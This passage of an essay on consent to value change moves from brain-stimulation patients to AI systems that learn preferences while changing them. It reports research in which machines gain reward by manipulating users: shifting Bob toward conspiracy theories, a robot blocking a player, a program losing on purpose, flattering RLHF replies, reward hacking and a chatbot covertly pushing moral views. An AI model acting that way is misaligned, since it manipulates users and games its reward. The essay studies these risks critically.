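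Requiring the Dutch patient to agree in both states could have trapped him in a cycle. Suppose he asked for stimulation when lucid and objected to it when manic. His doctors would turn it on at his request, then turn it off when he became manic and objected, and once lucid he would ask for it again. The rule makes more sense for an optional procedure, such as cosmetic surgery, because the patient can go without it until both answers agree. Ruth can't wait indefinitely, because her cancer is growing.

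Meier and D'Sa suggest recording Ruth's reasons in each state, word for word, and showing them to her in the other. She might notice that she had called the recovery intolerable only when her mood was low. If she still disagreed with herself, she would have no neutral state in which to decide, because the stimulator is always either on or off. They also consider following her latest answer, her earliest, or the one she gives in her usual state, but don't choose among these. An advantage of the last is that she will probably live with the result in that state.

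Ruth's low mood is a side effect, so her doctors should try to relieve it by adjusting the current before she makes a decision she can't reverse. They can't insist, though. Meier and D'Sa say that a competent patient may refuse to have her stimulator changed and still keep the right to decide about her treatment.

### Ulysses contracts

A patient who knows that his judgment will fail can leave instructions for doctors to follow even if he later objects. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had himself tied to the mast. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people have proposed such contracts especially for bipolar disorder and addiction. They are usually meant to apply even though the patient will probably still be legally competent when he objects. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective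 Disorder* proposes a weaker version, which doctors could enforce only if the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment.

The weaker version is enough for the Dutch patient's case. If, while manic, he demanded to leave the ward, his doctors could rely on what he had decided when lucid. A demand to switch off the stimulator would be different, because granting it would probably restore his capacity. His doctors could lower the current, wait until he was lucid and ask him what he wanted. That would respect his objection while leaving the decision to him when he was lucid.

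Before the current went back on, the Dutch patient could also have agreed to let his doctors lower it every few months and ask him again, even if he never objected. Ulysses knew that his crew would untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but the patient's mania had no natural end. Each review would leave him bedridden for some hours, and he might dread it, but it would give him back the right to withdraw, which mania would otherwise take away.

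Only the stronger version would bind someone whose values had changed but who still had capacity, such as the judge who is delighted with his compassion pill. Meier and D'Sa point out that in England and Wales an earlier decision can't bind a patient who still has capacity. Richter imagines a DBS patient who begins to treat everyone badly and feels authentic doing so. Richter thinks that removing the device against the patient's present wishes would be far too intrusive, even if he had asked beforehand for doctors to remove it in such a case. That seems right for forced brain surgery. If the patient were hurting people, others could still protect themselves as they would against anyone else.

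Laws differ on what an advance directive can authorize. *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* reports that an adult in Western Australia can consent to psychosurgery in an advance directive, though a tribunal must also approve the surgery. In the US state of Georgia, a directive can't give a surrogate the power to consent to psychosurgery.

### Leaving a study and losing the device

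When someone withdraws from a drug trial, she stops taking the drug. Someone with an implant might want to leave the study but keep the device, or have it switched off but avoid another operation. Zhao and Lin argue that these are separate decisions, and that researchers are wrong to treat withdrawal from a study as consent to removal.

People can come to experience a device as part of themselves. A woman known as Patient R had a brain implant that predicted her epileptic seizures and warned her to take medication. When she had to give it up against her will, she said she had lost a part of herself that nothing could replace. Zhao and Lin quote another study in which a user of a brain-controlled robotic arm stopped saying "I move the robotic arm" and began to say "I moved my arm".

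Zhao and Lin propose that an ethics committee work through these questions before anyone removes such a device:

1. Does the person depend on it, or experience it as part of herself?
2. Would keeping it be safe, and how much harm would removing it do?
3. What does she want now, having lived with it?
4. Can somebody maintain it, replace its batteries and pay for this?

If she wants to keep the device, and that is safe and practicable, they would let her keep it whatever the original form said. They accept that infection or a failing part can be a good reason for removal. Whether keeping it is practicable may often decide the matter. A right to keep the device is of little use if the company that made it has closed and nobody else can repair it. Zhao and Lin cite interviews with 23 researchers and 21 patients that found no clear standard for what should happen to experimental implants when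 a trial ends. Hubei province in China has set a fee of 3,139 yuan for removing a brain-computer interface but has no matching arrangement for keeping one, which may make removal the default.

The third question is harder for DBS than for a robotic arm. A paralysed woman will presumably still want to keep her robotic arm when it is switched off, but a DBS patient might want to keep his stimulator only while it is lifting his mood. If switching it off is safe, his doctors should offer to ask him whether he wants to keep it, both with it on and with it off, before they remove it or promise to maintain it for years.

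If a competent patient asks to stop stimulation, his doctors should warn him about the symptoms that may return and then switch it off. Leentjens and colleagues note that he largely depends on them to change the settings, whereas a patient on tablets can stop by himself. Surgery to remove the device can wait until he has lived without stimulation for a while, because he may want to resume it.

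## Machines that learn preferences while changing them

A doctor who adjusts a brain stimulator knows that the current may change what her patient wants, so she can switch it off and ask him again. Software can also change what people want, often without anyone checking. A video site or an AI assistant estimates its users' preferences from what they click on, say or approve of, acts on that estimate, and then updates the estimate from their response. If its actions have changed the users, the new estimate may match their current preferences very well but contain no information about what they wanted before.

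In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Her original instruction was a Ulysses contract, and the assistant now has to follow either that instruction or the new one.

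Training can make the problem worse. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant would then soothe her, and she would end up eating badly and feeling happy about it. When she agreed to get help with her diet, she did not agree to stop caring about her health.

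People may also be unsure what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) discusses a film recommender whose user is still working out which films he likes. If he enjoys his first thriller, the recommender may have uncovered a taste he already had or given him a new one.

### Asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a story about a child choosing a career to distinguish finding an answer from producing one. The child will become either a banker or a doctor, and decides by asking one parent, whose answer is final. Each career has its own reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the answer "banker" leads to 10 points and "doctor" to only 1. The child wants as many points as possible and can choose only which parent to ask.

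Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child expects | Average points from asking the mother | Average points from asking the father | What asking does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 5.5 | 5.5 | It reveals an answer that was already fixed. The process is neither riggable nor influenceable. |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | The child can't favour banking, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent settles the career. The process is influenceable but not riggable. |
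| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | The child picks the answer by picking the parent. The process is riggable. |

The definition of "riggable" compares all the policies a learner could follow, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let P(h given π) be the probability that policy π leads to the sequence of events h. Let e(h) be the reward function the learner has at the end of h, or an average if it is still unsure. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, this sum is the same for every policy:

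Σ P(h given π) × e(h)

If the parents answer independently, the sum is half the banker function plus half the doctor function, whichever parent the child asks. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the full banker function by asking the mother and the full doctor function by asking the father.

An uninfluenceable process must meet a stricter standard. Facts about the world must determine how likely each reward function is to be right, so that the learner's actions can only reveal those facts. Asking independent parents fails this standard because they sometimes disagree, and then only the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

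An influenceable process can go badly wrong even if nobody can rig it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it earn the point if its opponent wins. Pressing the button doesn't rig the process, since the program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. But losing is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to press the button and lose on purpose.

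Rigging can also waste points under every function the learner might end up with. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother now loses the child a point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 expected from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function.

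Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple programs on a small grid, where a program lost 0.1 points with each step. It could walk to either parent and be told which career to pursue, or it could walk to a pile of money (worth 10 points to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the program learned not to go to them. Its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers until a parent named one, so going straight to the money scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under this mixture. The same trip scored −0.1 under the doctor function, which either parent would have given it, and fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. A surgeon does something similar if she doesn't ask for her patient's consent because she expects him to refuse.

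The proposed remedy is to give the machine a goal that its own actions can't affect. Three instructions show how this works:

- If the machine must maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change what the envelope says.
- If it must maximise whatever reward is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself.
- If it must maximise the reward someone would have put there had nobody switched the machine on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

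An assistant with the last kind of instruction would serve the values the judge would have had if he had never used it. It could help him lose his racial aversion, because he would have wanted that anyway. But it would have to estimate those values without observing them, and it would ignore any values he gained through using it, even if he gained them from a good argument about sentencing that it had shown him.

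Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. This complicates consent, because a right to withdraw lets a person change what the machine does while it is running. If Alice can tell her assistant to stop, the assistant may be able to influence whether she does. Fixing its goal in advance would remove the reason to manipulate her, but it would also remove much of her say in what the assistant does.

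### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers often describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the machine takes an action, which affects what happens next, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The best policy has the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues extend this to people whose preferences change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

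- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, written θ, includes everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as values, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions available to the machine.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the machine's action.
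- R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ, so there is one for every state in Θ.

Two versions of the same person can give the same event different scores, so someone has to decide which version's scores to use before anyone can calculate a total.

In the main example, a machine can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the machine then does nothing for a step, he goes back to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the machine's actions like this:

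| | The machine does nothing | The machine shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step gets the score that Bob would give it in his state at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing conspiracy theories scores 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten steps they are 100 and 800. Influencing Bob therefore produces the higher total whenever the machine's horizon, the number of steps it plans for, exceeds two.

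Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would if the machine did nothing. Nobody has to intend the influence, and the machine doesn't have to persuade anyone. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player gradually comes to like whichever job she does. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves delivering onions can earn more points than one who loves delivering plates. A robot partner that maximises her enjoyment could do well by blocking her way to the plates until she starts delivering onions.

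They also prove a general result for a person with two possible states whom a machine can move permanently from one to the other. If his average score after the change can be higher than the best average he could have had without it, a machine with a long enough horizon will change him.

One objection is that natural Bob's −100 is too mild if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. If he says −1,000, influencing him gives the higher total only from the thirteenth step. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his 100 to 1,000, and influencing Bob would again give the higher total from the third step. As with the judge's two selves, somebody has to put both Bobs' scores on the same scale before adding them.

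The scores also don't determine whether the influence is bad. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, but many people would be glad to see Diana nudged. She presumably chose to use a personal trainer, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, and the table doesn't include that difference.

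### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the machine. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score a person in state θ would give step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the machine maximises the sum's expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
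|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person at each moment | It can pay to turn him into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The person at the start | It can lock in his old preferences or make his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ P(θₜ = θ without the machine) × r(θ, t), summed over every θ as well | The person he would have been without the machine | It gives no credit for improving on those preferences, and can still lead to bad influence |
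| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it would be without the machine | The person at each moment | It may leave the machine with little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | The person now | It ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), where θ* is a chosen state | Whichever version of him the designer considers right | Someone has to make that moral choice, and the influence may lead away from θ* |
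| ParetoUD | For every θ, Σ r(θ, t) must be at least as high as under inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another | Every version of him that could exist | It often permits only inaction |

Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves could be a ninth objective, but someone would still have to set the weights.

Final reward resembles the idea that later approval can justify a change, and has the same weakness. In Bob's case it favours influence even if the machine acts only once, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes would score the exposure at 100, whereas natural Bob would score inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar. People compare replies after reading them, so a reply can score well by flattering the reader or hiding information.

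Initial reward looks safer because it gives the machine no credit for pleasing a later self. It works well if Bob starts in his natural state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learned his preferences, it will keep feeding him theories and push him back if he drifts away from them by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every month might not help, because if the machine has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably say he wants more theories.

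Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write and keeps doing so after he comes to dislike it, which loses him 10 points a step by his new standards. Optimizing natural shifts reward would have the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the machine had left him alone.

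Shortening the planning horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible or useless to the machine, because a machine that plans one step ahead gains nothing from making Bob easier to please later. But a short horizon can also leave out delayed harm. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and a one-step plan counts only the click. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

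### Why the safest rule often permits only inaction

Under ParetoUD, the machine may follow a policy only if every version of the person that could exist rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for any version without making things worse for another.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Natural Bob gives inaction 10 at every step, the highest score he ever gives, so he would veto any policy that showed him a conspiracy theory. Inaction always passes because each policy is judged by whether it is worse than inaction.

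The rule gives some sensible answers about the judge. The pill for his racial aversion passes if he prefers it both before and after taking it. The compassion pill fails because his present self values taking it at 3 and refusing it at 6. But the rule also gives a veto to versions of him that don't exist yet. If a machine could turn the judge into a proud racist, that possible self could veto the pill for his aversion, even if the machine never made the change. So a machine that can change people in more ways may be allowed to do less for them under this rule.

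Inaction can also be hard to define. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default could change which policies pass.

The model also cannot directly represent preferences about being influenced, because its reward functions score events in the world but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Bob might be happy to change his mind after a long argument with a friend, but hate the idea of software changing it to keep him watching. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest letting people score such changes directly.

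ParetoUD also leaves out consent. If the judge would prefer to lose his aversion both before and after losing it, ParetoUD could allow someone to put the pill in his coffee without asking him. A designer could count "ask first" and "don't ask" as separate actions and let the judge score each one. Even then, his permission would only add points to a total, and other benefits could make up for its absence, whereas a doctor must accept a competent patient's refusal however much good the treatment would do.

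### Limits on how far a machine may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is implausible to try to stop AI systems from influencing preferences. They criticise ParetoUD for being likely to recommend inaction in many real situations. Their alternative is to let the machine pursue the person's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how much the machine may set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
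- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person may regret what happened, judged by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may move away from how they would develop under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the machine to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, if their preferences depend on those beliefs.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the machine to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

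The reflective-endorsement constraint is D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is their dissatisfaction, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. D is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. Bob the conspiracy theorist would not have preferred one, so his case satisfies the constraint. Kanwal and Tran mention that the constraint could instead require endorsement over a period, which might exclude his case if the period began before he changed.

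The other constraints therefore have to protect the judge. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories were false, but it doesn't apply to purely moral disagreements. A machine could make him as compassionate as the pill would and leave him with accurate beliefs, no inner conflict and no regrets. The main obstacle to such a change would then be the limit on how far his values may move.

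That limit measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. It would treat losing a racial prejudice the same as gaining one if the changes were equally large. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. They leave designers to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the size of each limit. They suggest that for educational software the right comparison might be a human tutor, which seems reasonable, since nobody expects a student to leave a good course with the same interests. But none of the five constraints requires anyone to ask for the person's permission, so they could only supplement consent, not replace it.

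### Assistants that hold people to their old values

A machine can also do harm by keeping people as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to value. At each step, three things happen:

1. The assistant's record of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values.
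2. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards that record.
3. The user's values also move a fraction w of the way towards the values that best suit present conditions.

If the best-suited values shift by v at every step, a user with no other influences ends up trailing behind them by:

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

At the simulations' standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user trails by 40 steps' worth of change. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), he would trail by 20. If the assistant updated its record faster (λ = 0.5), he would trail by 24.

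The user judges the assistant by how well it matches his own values, so he may not notice when both he and the assistant are badly out of date, and may go on trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". A sycophantic assistant would make the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch.

These results follow from the equations, and the most important assumption is that assistants pull people towards their past values. Experiments have shown chatbots shifting people's opinions, but they don't show that the shift is usually towards past values.

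As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant weakens its influence and updates its record faster when the user falls behind. In their simulations, this helps users recover after a sudden change in social conditions. Using it in real life, though, would require measuring how far a person's values are from the ones that best suit society. In a country that is becoming crueller, the values that make life easiest may be cruel ones. They acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their formula would count a principled dissident as having fallen behind.

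### Changed answers and changed values

All these proposals depend on finding out what people prefer, and people's answers can change even if their values don't. Developers often train AI systems by asking people to compare two pieces of behaviour. They then infer a reward function using a mathematical model of how people make such comparisons. If people don't compare things the way the model predicts, the reward function will be wrong.

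Developers usually try to improve the model, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers instead. Their volunteers learned to play a delivery game with a fixed scoring system, then compared short clips of a vehicle driving. Sensible ways to compare the clips include preferring the clip with more points and preferring the one in which the driver makes better decisions. A driver still on the way to the destination may have made excellent decisions but collected few points so far.

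The researchers tried to move volunteers towards one method or the other, and compared their answers with those of volunteers they left alone:

| What the researchers did | Volunteers per group | Moved answers towards comparing points? | Moved answers towards comparing decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught volunteers the method | 10 | Yes | Yes |
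| Taught the method in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had better immediate outcomes changed some answers. In a later version with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one method significantly moved people towards a different one.

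This could happen without anyone's values changing. Every volunteer in a given game learned the same scoring system, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they were trying to alter only how people expressed their preferences. That makes the method much less troubling than influencing Bob. But a machine that sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether they changed because the question was reworded or because the person's values changed. Doctors face a milder version of this problem, so they should ask a patient the same questions, in the same words, before and after a treatment.

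Tests on products in everyday use have a similar limitation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how a chatbot's developers trained it to attract more "Love" reactions from users. They randomly assigned people to the original chatbot, a moderately retrained version or an aggressively retrained one, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend.

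The experiment shows that training on users' reactions can produce more of those reactions, but not whether users came to want different things. They may have liked cheerful replies all along. To find out, the developers would need to ask the same people about their values before and after several months of use. As with a drug, they should also check whether any change lasts after people stop using the chatbot and whether it extends to matters the chatbot never discussed.

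## Chatbots that shift users' moral values, and what consent to that would need

In three experiments published in 2026, researchers asked people about their moral views before a conversation with a chatbot, right after it and again later. Two of the teams built chatbots to persuade people, and the third instructed its chatbots not to.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, or a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. They discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot for five minutes each. After each of the other four, they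 chatted with a similar bot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scenario again straight after the chat, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot had instructions to push each rating towards the other end of the scale. If a user had rated an act above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, it emphasised harms and unmet duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was told never to reveal which way it was pushing.

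Ratings moved in the direction the researchers intended. When people started below 5, their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat and was 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison included only 26 people. When they started above 5, it fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the chat. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

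When people rate something again, high ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose a student thinks the manager's favouritism is about a 6 but hurriedly presses 8. The next time she is asked, she will probably give a lower number. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it moves ratings in the same directions the chatbot was pushing them.

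The average rating in the control chats hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could have cancelled out. In a supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings at 5. Neither the high nor the low control ratings changed significantly over the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

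The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, the high control ratings had fallen too, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were after the chat. This closed part of the gap the chatbot had opened, though Teng and colleagues interpret the difference between the groups' changes as evidence that the persuasion lasted. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, but the supplement doesn't report that comparison.

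The claim that people didn't notice the persuasion also rests on indirect evidence. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot even when they notice it steering them. Teng and colleagues don't report asking whether anyone had felt pushed.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the regression problem by randomly assigning 124 people to one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules and the other from what would produce the most overall well-being. Regression would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain a difference between them. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with their chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

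Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group. People who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, but each person exchanged about 49 messages with a chatbot that kept making the same kind of argument, and most users would stop sooner.

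### Three chatbots told not to take sides

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something closer to everyday use by asking 200 American adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Everyone wrote their first and third pieces of advice alone. For the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed passage of AI-written considerations.

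The chatbots' instructions were to help people reason, without promoting any values or recommending anything. After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, with new questions each time. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into a score for how much people prioritised personal over social values:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

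Self-enhancement covers ambition and status, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each is scored relative to the person's average answer, so the score measures how much those values matter to them compared with their other values.

People who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), compared with people who read the passage. The difference had almost disappeared after the next task. Most of the shift came from people rating ambition and status higher. Their concern for others hardly fell, as measured before the adjustment for average answers.

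Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models pass on the individualism of the Western cultures that shaped them. The dilemmas may be a simpler explanation. Each involved someone whose plans clashed with their family's or partner's wishes, and discussing those plans at length could make ambition seem more important for a while. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the passage, so some of the effect might come from extra thinking time.

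### Changed verdicts and changed values

The shifts lasted two weeks in Teng's and Lyu's experiments but only minutes in Rahman's. This may be because Teng's and Lyu's teams asked about the same cases each time, whereas Rahman's team used a new dilemma and new questions. People may remember the conclusion they reached about a particular case without changing what they value in general. For example, if a chatbot persuades a judge to go easier on a colleague who heard a friend's case, the judge may still value impartiality as much as before.

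Another possible explanation is that deliberate persuasion has deeper effects than a conversation that takes no side. Lyu and colleagues' second experiment provides some support for this, because their chatbots also changed how people evaluated social policies. Short interventions on values can also have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without a chatbot, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating Teng's experiment and asking about new scenarios at the follow-up.

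### Whether ordinary use amounts to consent

Ordinary persuasion doesn't need permission in advance, and a chatbot that openly gives its best reasons seems no different from a friend who does. Teng's chatbot also gave reasons, so it did not simply bypass the user's reasoning. But it chose those reasons based on the number the user had entered, and would have argued the opposite for a different number. Most of us would feel wronged by a friend who secretly did that in every conversation.

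Nobody in Rahman's experiment was trying to change values, so the shift is more like a side effect. A company has to look for a side effect before it can disclose it. Rahman's team found this one with 200 people and a questionnaire, a study that a large company could easily afford.

As evidence that users have agreed to a chatbot's influence on their moral values, companies could cite the terms of service, a notice that the user is talking to an AI, and a warning that the conversation may shift those values.

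| Condition of consent | Terms of service | Notice that it is an AI | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to this particular change | No, unless they describe it | No | Yes, if the user then chooses to go on |
| Disclosure of the relevant facts | Rarely | Only one fact | Yes, if someone has measured the effect |
| Understanding | Unlikely, since few people read them | Only that it is a machine | Possibly |
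| Capacity | No | No | No |
| Freedom to refuse | Depends on the alternatives | Depends on the alternatives | Depends on the alternatives |
| Ability to withdraw | They can end the contract, not the effect | No | Helps the user notice a reason to stop |

The European Union's AI transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. This helps against chatbots that pose as humans, but it does little to stop chatbots from shifting users' moral values. The participants in Teng's and Rahman's experiments knew they were talking to a machine, and their answers still shifted.

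Warnings may not prevent the influence either. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. Even if warnings protect people poorly, they could still contribute to consent. Telling a patient that a drug causes drowsiness doesn't keep her awake, but it lets her decide whether to take it. The warning would have to be specific. The judge would learn much less from "This assistant may influence you" than from "after using this assistant, people cared more about personal success for a short time".

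A notice cannot give users the capacity to consent, and some chatbot users are children, who may lack it. Whether a user is free to refuse depends mostly on his circumstances. A judge can stop using a chatbot at home, but he has less choice if his court requires him to draft rulings with one.

Users can easily withdraw from a conversation by ending it, but its effects can last. Lyu's participants still showed them two weeks later. Users also need to notice a change before they can decide to reject it. Rahman and colleagues told participants the study's real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data. This was good practice, but withdrawing the data could not undo any effect the conversation had already had on them.

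### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation whether or not anyone consents to it. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, all of which must hold:

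1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

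There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and the harm. The company need not have intended to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that the ban on subliminal techniques covers techniques that influence how people form their values and opinions. A change in values is not enough on its own, because the other conditions still require distorted behaviour and significant harm. Open and accurate persuasion remains lawful even if it appeals to emotion. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation.

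A product that worked like Teng's chatbot might count as manipulative because it hides which way it is pushing users, but a small change in a rating is not significant harm. Rahman's chatbots used no such technique. If a chatbot covertly made the judge harsher and he gave people longer sentences, the ban could apply, because harm to others counts. A chatbot that covertly made him fairer would probably be lawful, even though he had not agreed to that change either.

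In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Consent to the images of identifiable people must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The Act's ban on manipulation, which the amendment left unchanged, doesn't mention consent, so it sets no comparable standard for AI systems that change what a person values.

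### Legitimate change without a consent form

In the series *The Value Change Problem*, the researcher Nora Ammann proposes a test that could apply both to AI and to the everyday value changes that nobody formally consents to. The test starts from three premises: values can change, some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems increasingly affect how values change. Developers should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

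Legitimacy here is about how a change happens, not whether the new values are better. Political philosophers similarly ask whether a government came to power properly, which is a different question from whether it governs well. Ammann looks at how far the person directed the change, and whether they could slow it, stop it or turn it in another direction. Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the test:

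- Daniel, like Callard's music student, suspects he is missing something and keeps listening until he loves jazz. This is legitimate.
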